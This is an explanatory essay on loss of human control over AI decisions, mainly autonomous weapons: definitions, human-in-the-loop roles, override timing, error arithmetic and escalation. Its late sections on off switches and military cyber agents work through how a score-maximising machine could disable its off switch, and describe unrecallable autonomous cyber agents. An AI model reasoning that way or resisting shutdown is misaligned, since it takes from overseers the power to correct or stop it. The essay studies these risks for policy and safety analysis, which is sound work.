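# Loss of Human Control over AI Decisions and the Argument from Autonomous Weapons

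## What it means to control a machine's decision

Humans lose control over an AI decision when software acts and the people responsible for it cannot foresee the action, understand it or stop it in time. The worry applies to many kinds of software, but the most cited case is the autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms and whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants new binding rules. The ICRC (2026) says the dangers of losing human judgement over life and death include harm to civilians and combatants, escalation of conflicts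 and difficulty in complying with the law.

A weapon does not deliberate, so "decision" has a narrower meaning in this debate. It is the point at which a program's output determines what happens next, such as which object becomes the target. Lundgren and Wood (2026) hold in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that machines only execute processes and never decide anything in the sense that matters to ethics or law.

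### Foreseeing, understanding and stopping

A person who controls a machine's decision can foresee what the machine will do in given circumstances, understand why it produced a particular output, and stop it in time. The last ability is the power to override the machine, which means stopping or changing its action before it takes effect. Someone using a hand tool has all three abilities and doesn't need to distinguish them, but someone operating automatic machinery often has some without the others.

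Many warships carry an automatic close-in gun, such as the American Phalanx, as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, the gun's computer uses its own radar to measure the range, speed and course of each object it detects, and fires at any object whose measurements fall within programmed limits. Crews use this mode because people react too slowly. A missile three kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, will arrive in ten seconds, and in that time an officer would have to notice it on a display, rule out a friendly aircraft, and give an order.

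An engineer who knows the gun's program can explain every shot it fires and still be unable to prevent one. A sailor beside the hold-fire switch can stop the gun if the object approaches slowly enough, even though he may have no idea what the limits are. Foresight is a matter of degree, since the crew knows before switching to automatic that the gun will fire at fast objects closing on the ship, but not which object will come or when. An airliner off its route and a missile are different things to the crew, but the gun will treat them differently only if its measurements of them differ.

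A system is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot follow why it produced an output. Opacity prevents them from understanding the system and usually takes away some of their ability to predict what it will do, but it does not stop them from switching it off. Great speed can make the off switch useless, even on a machine that everyone understands. Anyone who says that a weapon is "under control" therefore has to specify which of these abilities they mean and who has it.

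### Defining an autonomous weapon by what it does

Most participants in the debate start from two definitions, both of which define an autonomous weapon by what it does. Neither requires artificial intelligence, and many air-defence weapons with automatic modes run on fairly simple rules. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the American forces, covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Its 2026 paper changes this to "select and engage", which brings the two wordings closer.

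The ICRC adds that, after a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers a strike when it matches a "target profile", the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as a target. It points out that the user therefore doesn't choose or know the specific target, or know exactly when and where the force will fall. The American department's definition includes neither point, but adds that a weapon remains autonomous when an operator can override it. The department calls such weapons "operator-supervised", and the ship's gun is one of them. Three senior officials must generally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but the department exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed vessels against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people.

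The American definitions set the lower boundary of autonomy with a further category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The department says such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class such as a model of tank. A weapon is therefore autonomous if a person chooses the class and the machine chooses the target within it, which is much the same boundary as the one set by the ICRC's target profile.

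Lundgren and Wood call this the standard view and find it too broad for most purposes. It covers anti-radar missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines, some of them decades old, and a strict reader could extend it to combat dogs or to a chatbot that selects people online and "engages" them with propaganda. (The American directive doesn't apply to mines or cyber weapons, though its definition doesn't exclude them.) Lundgren and Wood criticize the narrower definitions more strongly. The British defence ministry once reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no such weapons and planned none. Other scholars require that the weapon be able to alter its own internal states, and perhaps its own rules of operation. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could test a self-altering weapon as the law requires,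 so this definition would decide whether autonomous weapons are legal before anyone had argued the question.

Their base definition covers machine-based weapon systems that, "if properly functioning", can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. The qualification matters in a debate about accidents, because a rule that covered only properly functioning weapons would, read strictly, stop applying when one malfunctioned. They also report that the CCW's group of governmental experts agreed in 2026 on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that adds the capability to engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. They think this definition is still too broad, because falling debris from an intercepted missile can kill someone.

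The breadth is useful for the question of control because it lets the record of old and simple weapons count as evidence about new ones. That evidence does not carry over automatically, since a mine and a drone with a trained vision program fail in different ways.

### Drones, decision support and the loop

Public discussion often confuses autonomous weapons with remotely piloted drones and decision-support systems. A remotely piloted drone is no more autonomous than a crewed aircraft if its pilot picks the target. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), armed forces have used such systems since the 1970s, at first as elaborate decision trees. Current ones sift satellite images, intercepted calls and social media, and some nominate people or buildings for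 attack. The paper says the main fear with decision support is that people will hand over their judgement to the software while formally still making the decision, whereas the fear with autonomous weapons is mostly about whether the machine will reliably recognise the right target when nobody is checking.

A single machine can belong to more than one category. Engineers divide an attack into stages, commonly finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing, and a weapon may be automatic in some stages and manual in the rest. Lundgren and Wood therefore prefer to speak of autonomous functions. They think a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified raises fewer problems than one that finds the target and then passes it to a person to follow.

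Human control is most often described in terms of a "loop". Humans are in the loop if a person must approve each action, on the loop if a person watches and can stop the machine, and out of the loop if nobody takes part after activation. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, in the law and policy journal Just Security, roughly equates the first position with the American semi-autonomous category and the second with the operator-supervised one.

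Describing an operator as "in the loop" or "on the loop" is a poor guide to actual control, partly because the same hardware can be used either way. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. The company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final choice to engage or abort, which puts the operator in the loop. The difference depends on a standing order, which a commander can change much faster than a factory can modify the drone. The operator's position can also change in mid-flight without anyone deciding that it should, because some Ukrainian manufacturers sell modules that let a drone finish its attack when jamming cuts the radio link.

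Saying that a person is "in the loop" also doesn't specify when they made the decision. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. A person approved the formation as a target, but it is unclear whether that approval still covers a lone tank the swarm finds under some trees, and what responsibility the commander bears if the strike turns out to be unlawful. The phrase also doesn't specify what the person knows. Someone who approves a target every few seconds from a screen, with no independent view of the scene, is in the loop but may have less control than a supervisor who has ten minutes to decide and can see the scene through binoculars.

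American policy does not use the phrase "human in the loop". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, noted this before the 2023 revision in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, made the same point about the revised text. Michael Horowitz had been the Pentagon official in charge of the revision. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and people can exercise that judgement when they design, test or launch a weapon as well as when it fires. Many states and campaigners prefer the standard of meaningful human control, which they define in several ways but which requires that people have enough knowledge and power over an attack to be responsible for it. One of the main points of dispute is whether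 judgement at earlier stages can replace judgement during use. *Operationalising human control*, published by the defence website Grounded Curiosity, argues that earlier input cannot replace control during use, and that weapons may have to run at human speed to allow that control.

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the American directive. *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the new version treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. Some software now treated as decision support would then count as a weapon system.

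### Written rules and trained classifiers

How well people can foresee a machine's behaviour depends a great deal on how its makers built it. Suppose the ship's gun fires at any object that is within three kilometres, closes at more than 200 metres a second, and holds a steady bearing. Even if this is a bad rule, an officer can read the three conditions and work out its mistakes in advance. A friendly jet that dives towards the ship at speed will meet all three, and the gun will fire. A slow drone with a bomb will fail the speed condition, and the gun will let it through.

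An image classifier, by contrast, processes a picture as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. It multiplies and adds these numbers in successive layers, using millions of internal values called weights, and produces a score for each category, such as 0.97 for "tank". The weapon treats the object as a target if the score passes a threshold. Training software, not a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary values, compares the scores with labels that people have attached to example pictures, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats the comparison and adjustment a very large number of times.

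Training produces a set of weights that separates the examples by whatever features happen to distinguish them. If most of the tanks in the examples stood in open fields and most of the lorries stood on roads, the field may count towards the score as much as the gun barrel does, and a tractor in a field could then be classified as a tank. Nobody can see this by reading the weights the way the officer read the rule. Researchers have methods for probing a network, but the usual way to learn how a classifier treats a picture is to run it on that picture, and there are too many possible pictures to test. The number of possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all of these images are meaningless noise, but the realistic ones still far outnumber any test set.

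Testing gives users some foresight. If a classifier mislabels one picture in a hundred under test, they can expect about that rate in similar conditions, though they won't know which picture it will get wrong. Conditions are less likely to stay similar in war, because the enemy has every reason to change them with camouflage, decoys and smoke. Wood and colleagues discuss the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software reportedly learned from more than 800,000 images. They calculate that these would make about 9 hours of film at cinema speed, or under 4 hours at 60 frames a second, and ask whether that is enough for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles with people inside. The comparison is striking but somewhat unfair. As they concede, the developers probably chose the images with care, and variety matters more than running time. Even ten times as many images would not be enough,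 by number alone, to establish whether the missile is reliable.

Trained classifiers still outperform written rules at the task itself, since nobody has managed to write a rule that recognises a tank from any angle in any weather. But it is harder to understand how a trained classifier reaches its decisions.

### Losing a decision and losing a system

People use "loss of control" in two senses that they rarely distinguish. Loss of control over a decision means that nobody can foresee, understand or stop a particular machine action in time. Loss of control over a system means that an AI system keeps acting against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably constrain it or shut it down. If the ship's gun fires at a friendly helicopter, and a sailor then switches it off and it stays off, the crew has lost control over a decision but not over the system. The reverse can also happen. Operators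 might understand every step an AI agent takes as it copies itself to new computers and still fail to stop it.

Most writing on AI risk uses the second sense. One example is the International AI Safety Report 2026, prepared by an international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) cite it among the works that understand the danger as AI systems operating outside human control. They complain that the literature seldom explains what control is before describing its loss. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires that people can set and revise their goals; that they have a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening; that they have enough capacity, including reaction time, to deal with disturbances; and that the parts of the organisation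 work towards roughly the same goals.

On this account, control comes in levels, and a particular person or group always holds it. A crew can lose control of a single engagement but keep control of the ship, and an admiral can keep control of a campaign in which several crews have lost theirs. Disruption alone can also make people lose control, without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues add that writers often assume that losing control of AI systems leads to losing influence over the world, without showing concretely how. The same caution applies to inferring from one wrong shot that nobody can restrain the system.

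One objection is that people cannot lose control they never had. This has some force in the case of the gun, since no crew could ever judge each missile in the last ten seconds of its flight. Officers who use the gun are doing something closer to delegation, because they deliberately give up the individual decision in exchange for a chance of survival. But delegation can be a mistake, particularly when the person delegating has misjudged what the machine will do.

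### The argument

The fear that autonomous weapons inspire can be set out as a chain of claims.

1. People cannot follow or stop some of the decisions that AI systems make.
2. Such systems sometimes do what nobody intended.
3. Without correction, the error runs to completion or repeats.
4. When the decision is to use force, people die and conflicts may widen.
5. Therefore people should not delegate the use of force to such systems.

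Some add a wider claim:

6. Arming such systems makes loss of control over AI in general more likely, or more harmful when it occurs.

Claim 1 joins two abilities with an "or", and each needs its own evidence. Theory about speed, opacity and scale can show when correction is impossible in principle, but experiments on people are needed to learn whether they catch a machine's errors when they have the time and the means. The claim is also limited by the word "some". Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one kind of military AI often fails to transfer to another, so a finding about image classifiers is weak evidence about a gun with three written conditions.

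Accident records and tests of AI models both bear on claim 2. In weapons policy, the outcome is called an unintended engagement, which is an attack on a person or object that the weapon's users did not mean to attack. It does not require a malfunction, since a gun that fires at a friendly jet within its limits has followed its program exactly. The American department's list of causes of failure includes coding errors, operators' mistakes, jamming, decoys and situations that nobody anticipated.

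The third claim depends on the setting in which the machine operates. A fleet of drones running the same software can repeat an error many times before anyone sees a pattern, whereas a single missile can make it only once. The natural evidence comes from accidents with automated weapons and accidents in financial trading, where programs react to one another in fractions of a second and leave precise records. For the fourth claim, deaths can be observed in war, but escalation is harder to attribute to the machines because a war that widened might have widened anyway.

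Claim 5 does not follow from claims 1 to 4 alone. It also requires a comparison with soldiers, who sometimes shoot the wrong people too, and a judgement about how much risk is tolerable. The American department disagrees with the ICRC on this point. It accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes fail, undertakes to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and says that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging. Somebody can therefore accept claims 1 to 4 and reject claim 5 if they think the remaining errors are fewer, or less bad, than those of the alternative. Evidence about accidents can affect this dispute, but it will do little to persuade people who think a machine should not take the decision to kill, however accurate it is.

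Claim 6 is about systems, not single decisions, so the example of the ship's gun helps little, because the gun cannot resist the sailor at the switch. The relevant evidence comes from tests and incidents in which general-purpose AI models have had the power to act. The "more harmful" part of the claim is easier to support, because a system that escapes its operators can do more damage with weapons than without them. The "more likely" part needs a mechanism. Wood and colleagues suggest part of one: faster combat may lead commanders to treat the human as a bottleneck and reduce the human role. If armed forces then build their command systems around machines that nobody expects to interrupt, they may lose the habit and the means of interrupting them. This conjecture is as much about institutions as software, so laboratory tests would address only part of it.

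## Why speed, opacity and scale can defeat human correction

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), explained in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) how people could lose the power to correct a machine they had built. He granted that engineers may eventually be able to understand any machine, but worried that they might understand it too late. Just as a car may hit a wall before its driver can brake, a machine can finish its task long before anyone has worked out what it was doing, and by then criticism has no effect.

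Wiener added that an off switch is useful only if the person beside it knows when to use it. He compared this to ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles work but the patient falls over because the body sends no signals about its position. His other example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Bottle-making is not especially fast, but the owner still loses control because the information reaches him more slowly than the bottles accumulate.

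Wiener concluded that if nobody can interfere with a machine once it has started, its purpose had better be "the purpose which we really desire" and not an imitation of it. Applying this to war, he argued that a machine would have to learn to fight from war games, since humanity would not survive enough real wars to train it. If the game's scoring differed from the country's actual goals, the machine might achieve a winning score at the cost of national survival.

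Wiener's evidence included a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. Wiener observed that such programs could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Samuel replied in the journal Science four months later. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will", and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. Apart from infrequent malfunctions, he argued, a machine's output comes only from what people put into it. He held this view for decades. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments drafted for a mathematician in Pittsburgh, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human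 failings.

Wiener's main argument requires only a machine that outpaces its supervisors and a purpose that they have stated imperfectly. Samuel was right that a machine needs no will of its own to act and that responsibility stays with people, but neither point answers this argument. A ship's gun that fires at a friendly jet has no hostile aim, and somebody set its limits. Samuel also concedes part of Wiener's argument with his phrase about derived intentions. The programmer of a learning machine supplies examples and a rule for adjusting the weights. These determine which outcomes the weights come to favour, but the programmer may have no idea which outcomes those are.

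In 1981 Samuel made a better argument by appealing to the record of computers, which over two decades had brought large benefits and no catastrophe. However, as he noted, people had mostly used computers to store and process information, and a clerk who finds a mistake in a ledger a week later can usually still correct it. Wiener's argument concerns uses where people cannot correct a mistake after that long. Wiener did overreach when he went on to the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prophecy that machines would come to dominate mankind, because slow human reactions do not imply that they will. He also passed over the obvious precaution that people who cannot interrupt a machine, and are unsure of its purpose, can still limit where and for how long it runs.

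### When an override arrives in time

Wiener's argument amounts to an inequality. An override works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit < time until the action takes effect.

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a drone dives at a vehicle and will hit it in 12 seconds. The supervisor notices the dive after 3 seconds, needs 5 more to see that the vehicle is an ambulance, and takes 2 to decide to abort. The radio takes 1 second to deliver the order, so it arrives after 11 seconds and the ambulance survives. If jamming delayed the order by 2 seconds, it would arrive too late and the people in the ambulance would be killed. The same would happen if the supervisor had a few more drones on the same screen and they delayed him or her in noticing the dive by more than a second.

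Speed, opacity and scale affect different parts of the inequality. A faster weapon leaves less time before the action takes effect. Opacity makes the supervisor slower to understand the action, because they can see what the machine is doing but not whether it has detected something that justifies it. Scale makes the supervisor slower to notice the action, because each person has more machines to watch. Fixing one delay may achieve little. A radio with no delay, for example, would save the supervisor only one second of the eleven. Average times can also mislead, because a supervisor who is just fast enough on average may still be too late in nearly half of cases.

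People can notice a fault quickly and still fail to understand what the system is doing. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice disabled the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots correctly identified the fault within eleven seconds, while the aircraft was still flying normally. They then misread its behaviour until it stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Scharre attributes their confusion partly to poor displays and opaque automation.

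Scharre says effective control depends on being able to predict what a system will do and to correct it when it fails. With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits, so there is no deadline, but the person still needs enough information to judge and must do more than press a button. A human on the loop has to intervene in time. With a human out of the loop, nobody can correct the machine until it has finished, as when a thermostat fails while a family is on holiday. Scharre's example of a nominal override is a steering wheel in a self-driving car. In dense traffic at highway speed, it gives an inattentive driver "merely the illusion of control", whereas an attentive driver in a slow car could use it to prevent a disaster. Chin and colleagues make the more general point that people can lose control when they have too little time to react, too little reach, or information that lags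 behind events.

The inequality is close to a truism, but whether a given weapon satisfies it has to be measured. Engineers can measure radio delays and flight times fairly easily. The time people take to notice and understand a fault depends on their workload, training and displays, and only experiments on people can establish it.

### How much harm before the stop

A weapon that attacks repeatedly can do harm until someone stops it. Scharre calls this harm the weapon's "damage potential" and says it depends on the hazard of the task, the delay before correction, the speed of engagements, the ammunition carried and the range. A simple product captures several of these factors:

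expected wrongful attacks = N × r × p × t

Here N is the number of weapons in action, r is the number of attacks each weapon makes per hour, p is the probability that an attack hits someone or something the users did not mean to attack, and t is the number of hours before the weapons stop.

In an invented example, 50 drones each make 6 attacks an hour, 2% of the attacks are errors, and the operators need 20 minutes to stop the fleet. The fleet makes 50 × 6 × 0.02 × ⅓ = 2 wrongful attacks before it is stopped. If a shared fault raises the error rate to 60%, it makes 60 in the same 20 minutes. If the error rate stays at 2% but the operators lose contact for 5 hours, it makes 30 in that time. Wrongful attacks can therefore multiply even when the radio works perfectly, or when the software performs as well as it did under test.

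A shared fault is plausible because the drones run the same program, which produces the same output when given the same input. If low winter sun makes one drone mistake a tractor for a tank, the other 49 will make the same mistake in the same light. Scharre reports that when eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. The line's location was well known, but testing had not shown how the software would react to crossing it.

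Correlation between errors matters even when it leaves the average error rate unchanged. In 20 minutes the invented fleet makes 100 attacks. If each has an independent 2% chance of error, the probability of ten or more wrongful attacks is below 1 in 10,000. A second fleet might make no errors in 29 operations out of 30, but meet some condition in the thirtieth that causes 60. It would also average two wrongful attacks per operation, an error rate of 2%. Sooner or later the second fleet will cause a massacre, but a test report that gives only the error rate would look the same for both.

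Scharre contrasts this with soldiers, who differ from one another, so thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake. The contrast is persuasive for judgements made on the spot, but less so for mistakes passed down the chain of command, because troops given the same wrong map or false report will also err together. Even then, some of them may look at the building in front of them and question the order.

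An enemy can also raise the error rate on purpose. Hackers who find a weakness in one drone can probably use it against the whole fleet, and a decoy that deceives one drone may deceive them all. Armies could make such shared failures less likely by buying software from several makers, at some expense, but programs trained on similar pictures might still share blind spots, and these may not be ones a person would think of. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment on neural networks that generally identified objects as well as people did. The networks labelled images resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Researchers had made these images specially, so the result doesn't show how often networks err in ordinary use, but it suggests that supervisors cannot predict a network's mistakes by imagining their own.

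### Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that in some systems, small failures can combine to cause disasters. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure triggers the next too fast for anyone to intervene. A post office, by contrast, is loosely coupled, because if a sorting machine breaks, the letters pile up while someone repairs it.

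Perrow's main example, which Scharre retells, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which then shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, but they needed a valve that someone had left closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators faced some 2,000 alarms, and they took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck one.

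Scharre thinks modern weapons have the same two properties. He cites figures of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code for average industry software, and 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases after rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest of these rates would leave about 2,000 errors. Most would be harmless by themselves, but testers also have to consider combinations, and thirty components with two states each can be combined in more than a billion ways. NASA reduced the errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but that took teams of engineers, and the software had only about 500,000 lines. The problem is worse in war because the enemy is looking for combinations that the testers missed.

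Scharre follows Perrow in calling accidents in such systems inevitable over a long enough time. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because it applies to simple machines as well as complex ones. Any machine with a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of failure per mission has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand missions. The theory's distinctive claim is that designers often cannot estimate the probability of failure, because they cannot list all the ways in which the parts might interact. This is difficult to test, since an accident seems to confirm it and its defenders can attribute a decade without one to luck. The theory supports the claim that machines will sometimes do what nobody intended, but a commander cannot use it to compare their error rate with that of soldiers.

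Scharre makes a stronger argument that does not depend on Perrow. He compares four anti-radar weapons that could all use the same sensor and targeting program. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose position the operator already knows or suspects. The Harpy, a single-use drone, can circle over a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives into a radar when it finds one. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry missiles and return to base, but only one of them needs human approval before each shot.

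Scharre then supposes that the program mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. A HARM will hit such an object only if one is in view during those few minutes, and the operator can decline to fire again. A Harpy has longer to come across one, and its operators may be unable to recall it, but it can make the mistake only once. The drone that asks for approval gives its controller a chance to catch each mistake. The fully autonomous drone can keep attacking wrong targets until it has no missiles left, possibly over thousands of miles. The program has the same flaw in all four cases, so the difference in damage comes entirely from what people have allowed the weapon to do.

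This argument is based on how autonomous weapons are designed, not on observed failures. It is that an autonomous weapon has the potential to do more damage than the same weapon with a human in the loop. This does not mean that autonomous weapons fail more often, and Scharre accepts that they may fail less often than weapons under human control.

### When two automated forces meet

Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because the weapon does not come back. But Scharre points out that a government could send a reusable drone to patrol during a crisis, before any fighting. The government might then have delegated to the drone both the choice of target and the decision to start hostilities.

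The danger increases if the other side has done the same. Suppose one navy's drones jam and approach any radar that locks on to them, while another navy's boats fire at anything that approaches while jamming. Each navy would call its own rule defensive. When they meet, a routine radar lock by one of the boats leads to shooting within seconds. Neither navy could have discovered this in testing, because each keeps its software secret from the other.

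Arms Control Today's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* makes the general argument that two adversaries' systems would produce a sequence of events that "could never be trained, tested, nor truly foreseen". It cites costly interactions between trading algorithms as a warning. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) draw on the Cold War and experience with remotely controlled systems to conclude that autonomous weapons will spread, fuel an arms race, and make crises more likely to escalate. The physicist Mark Gubrud, in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, recalls that many Cold War alarms ended safely because one person or a few people decided not to take the next step, whereas a machine would have executed its program.

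All of these arguments rely on analogy rather than on any observed case of two autonomous forces escalating a conflict. The comparison with trading is supported by evidence, including records of the 2010 market crash, but it is imperfect because trading programs can react to one another across a whole market almost instantly, whereas weapons have to be within range. Leaders can also refuse to widen a clash that machines have started, and they may find this easier if it has destroyed only machines. Gubrud replies that it is hard for people to stay calm while their systems report an attack, and that by the time they have identified a false alarm, the weapons may already be fighting. This is a good reason to expect accidental skirmishes, but a war would take further decisions, unless governments had automated those too.

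Automation could also slow a crisis down. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) says that autonomous systems in nuclear operations could reduce accidents and give leaders more time, though it also lists machine speed and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence) among the possible causes of unintended escalation. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, argues that the effect on stability will probably depend as much on what a state believes a system can do as on what the system can do. A government might therefore rush because it overestimates its rival's machines.

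Scharre has proposed "rules of the road" between states, with humans in the battle networks as fail-safes. Gubrud doubts that governments which cannot agree on a simple ban could negotiate anything so complicated, but the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement suggests they could. The American and Soviet navies never banned each other's warships, but they did agree on how their ships should behave when they met. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* offers the agreement as the model for a similar one on autonomous systems.

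### Limits on time, area and ammunition

Designers can cap the damage a faulty weapon does by giving it a timer, confining it to an area, or loading it with little ammunition. These limits work even if no operator notices the fault or steps in. The table applies two of them to the hypothetical fleet of 50 drones and gives the expected number of wrongful attacks.

| Case | No limit | Four missiles per drone | Shuts down after one hour |
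|---|---|---|---|
| 2% error, stopped after 20 minutes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 60% error, stopped after 20 minutes | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2% error, no contact for 5 hours | 30 | 4 | 6 |
| 60% error, no contact for 5 hours | 900 | 120 | 180 |

The limits greatly reduce the damage from lost contact, but they don't reduce the damage from a shared fault that operators stop within 20 minutes, because the fleet has already made its 60 wrongful attacks by then. A commander who feared such a fault would do better to send five drones first and check the results, which would cut the expected number of wrongful attacks to 6. Limits on area instead lower the probability of error by keeping the weapon away from anything it might wrongly attack, such as by confining it to a stretch of sea without civilian ships.

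A limit is only as reliable as the part that enforces it. A simple clock that cuts the power doesn't depend on the targeting software, so it will probably work when that software fails. A boundary based on satellite navigation is less reliable because the enemy can jam or falsify the signal. Limits can also make a weapon less useful. A Harpy that shut down after five minutes could hardly search for hidden radars. And although limits cap the number of attacks, they don't cap the harm each one does. One missile fired at the wrong ship during a crisis could do more harm than thirty wrongful attacks in the middle of a war.

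An uncorrected error therefore runs to completion or repeats unless something stops it, and that need not be a person. Physical weapons are limited in this way even if nobody designs the limit. Dubber and Lazar (2025) note in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that any such weapon depends on fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so a single rogue machine would resemble an industrial accident more than a catastrophe.

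### Off switches and corrigibility

The claim that arming AI makes a wider loss of control more likely concerns systems that might prevent a person from switching them off, which neither the ship's gun nor the invented drones do. Wiener anticipated this problem when he compared machines to slaves, whose masters wanted them to be both intelligent and obedient. He wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Later researchers analysed the problem mathematically.

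The problem arises for any machine that chooses the action with the highest expected score. Suppose finishing a task scores 10, being switched off scores 0, and there is a 30% chance that an operator will press the switch. Leaving the switch alone has an expected score of 7, and disabling it has a score of 10, so the machine disables it. The machine needs no survival instinct to do this. Disabling the switch is what Samuel called a subsidiary intention, one derived by rule from a goal that a person put in.

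Corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown, is hard to specify. Suppose a machine scores 10 for completing its task. If the designer gives it 12 for being switched off, it does best by getting someone to press the switch. If the designer gives it exactly 10, it has no reason to interfere with the switch, but also no reason to keep the switch working or build one into its copies. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues examined proposals of this kind in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found none that met all their requirements.

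*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) takes another approach, modelling a machine that is uncertain what its operator wants. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the operator decide. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the operator and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Proposing the action is worth 6 on average if the operator always judges correctly, because the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't. A machine that maximises the operator's benefit will therefore let the operator decide and won't disable its off switch.

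The result depends on the machine's uncertainty and the operator's competence. A machine that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting. In the example, waiting also loses its advantage once the operator is wrong 40% of the time. The argument for deference is weakest in war, because the basic game has no penalty for delay, while in combat the target may escape or fire first. If that penalty were more than 4 points, acting at once would score higher even with a perfect operator.

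Both papers prove results about idealised machines that calculate explicit scores. Engineers train today's AI models on examples and feedback, and nobody can tell from a model's weights what score, if any, it maximises. The proofs explain why a machine could resist shutdown without malice or malfunction, but tests are needed to find out whether real models do, and researchers have begun to run them.

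### From war to a wider loss of control

War could lead to a loss of control only if armed forces deployed an AI system that pursued a goal its operators did not intend, the system resisted or evaded their attempts to stop it, and it had the means to do serious harm. Recent work on war deals mostly with the pressure to deploy AI and the means of harm.

Dubber and Lazar think both are greatest in cyberspace, where AI agents could plan and carry out cyberattacks for a state without human direction. Software can copy itself and needs no fuel or ammunition, so the limits that contain a rogue drone do not apply. They expect states to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threats to such services are a means of coercion. Smaller powers without nuclear weapons may also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an attack destroys their leadership or cuts them off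 from the network. Operators could not call back such an agent, because it is designed to act after they are gone. Dubber and Lazar argue that these incentives push states to field the agents as soon as they can, even without full testing.

Their technical evidence is partly empirical. They go through the seven stages of a cyberattack defined by the arms company Lockheed Martin, from reconnaissance to the final objective, and cite AI tools that could already perform or assist each one. As of 2025, they judged autonomous decisions in the last stage to be the weakest link and knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a complete agent. The contrast with physical weapons is also a little too sharp, since an agent that relies on a large AI model needs powerful computers, which defenders can find and disconnect.

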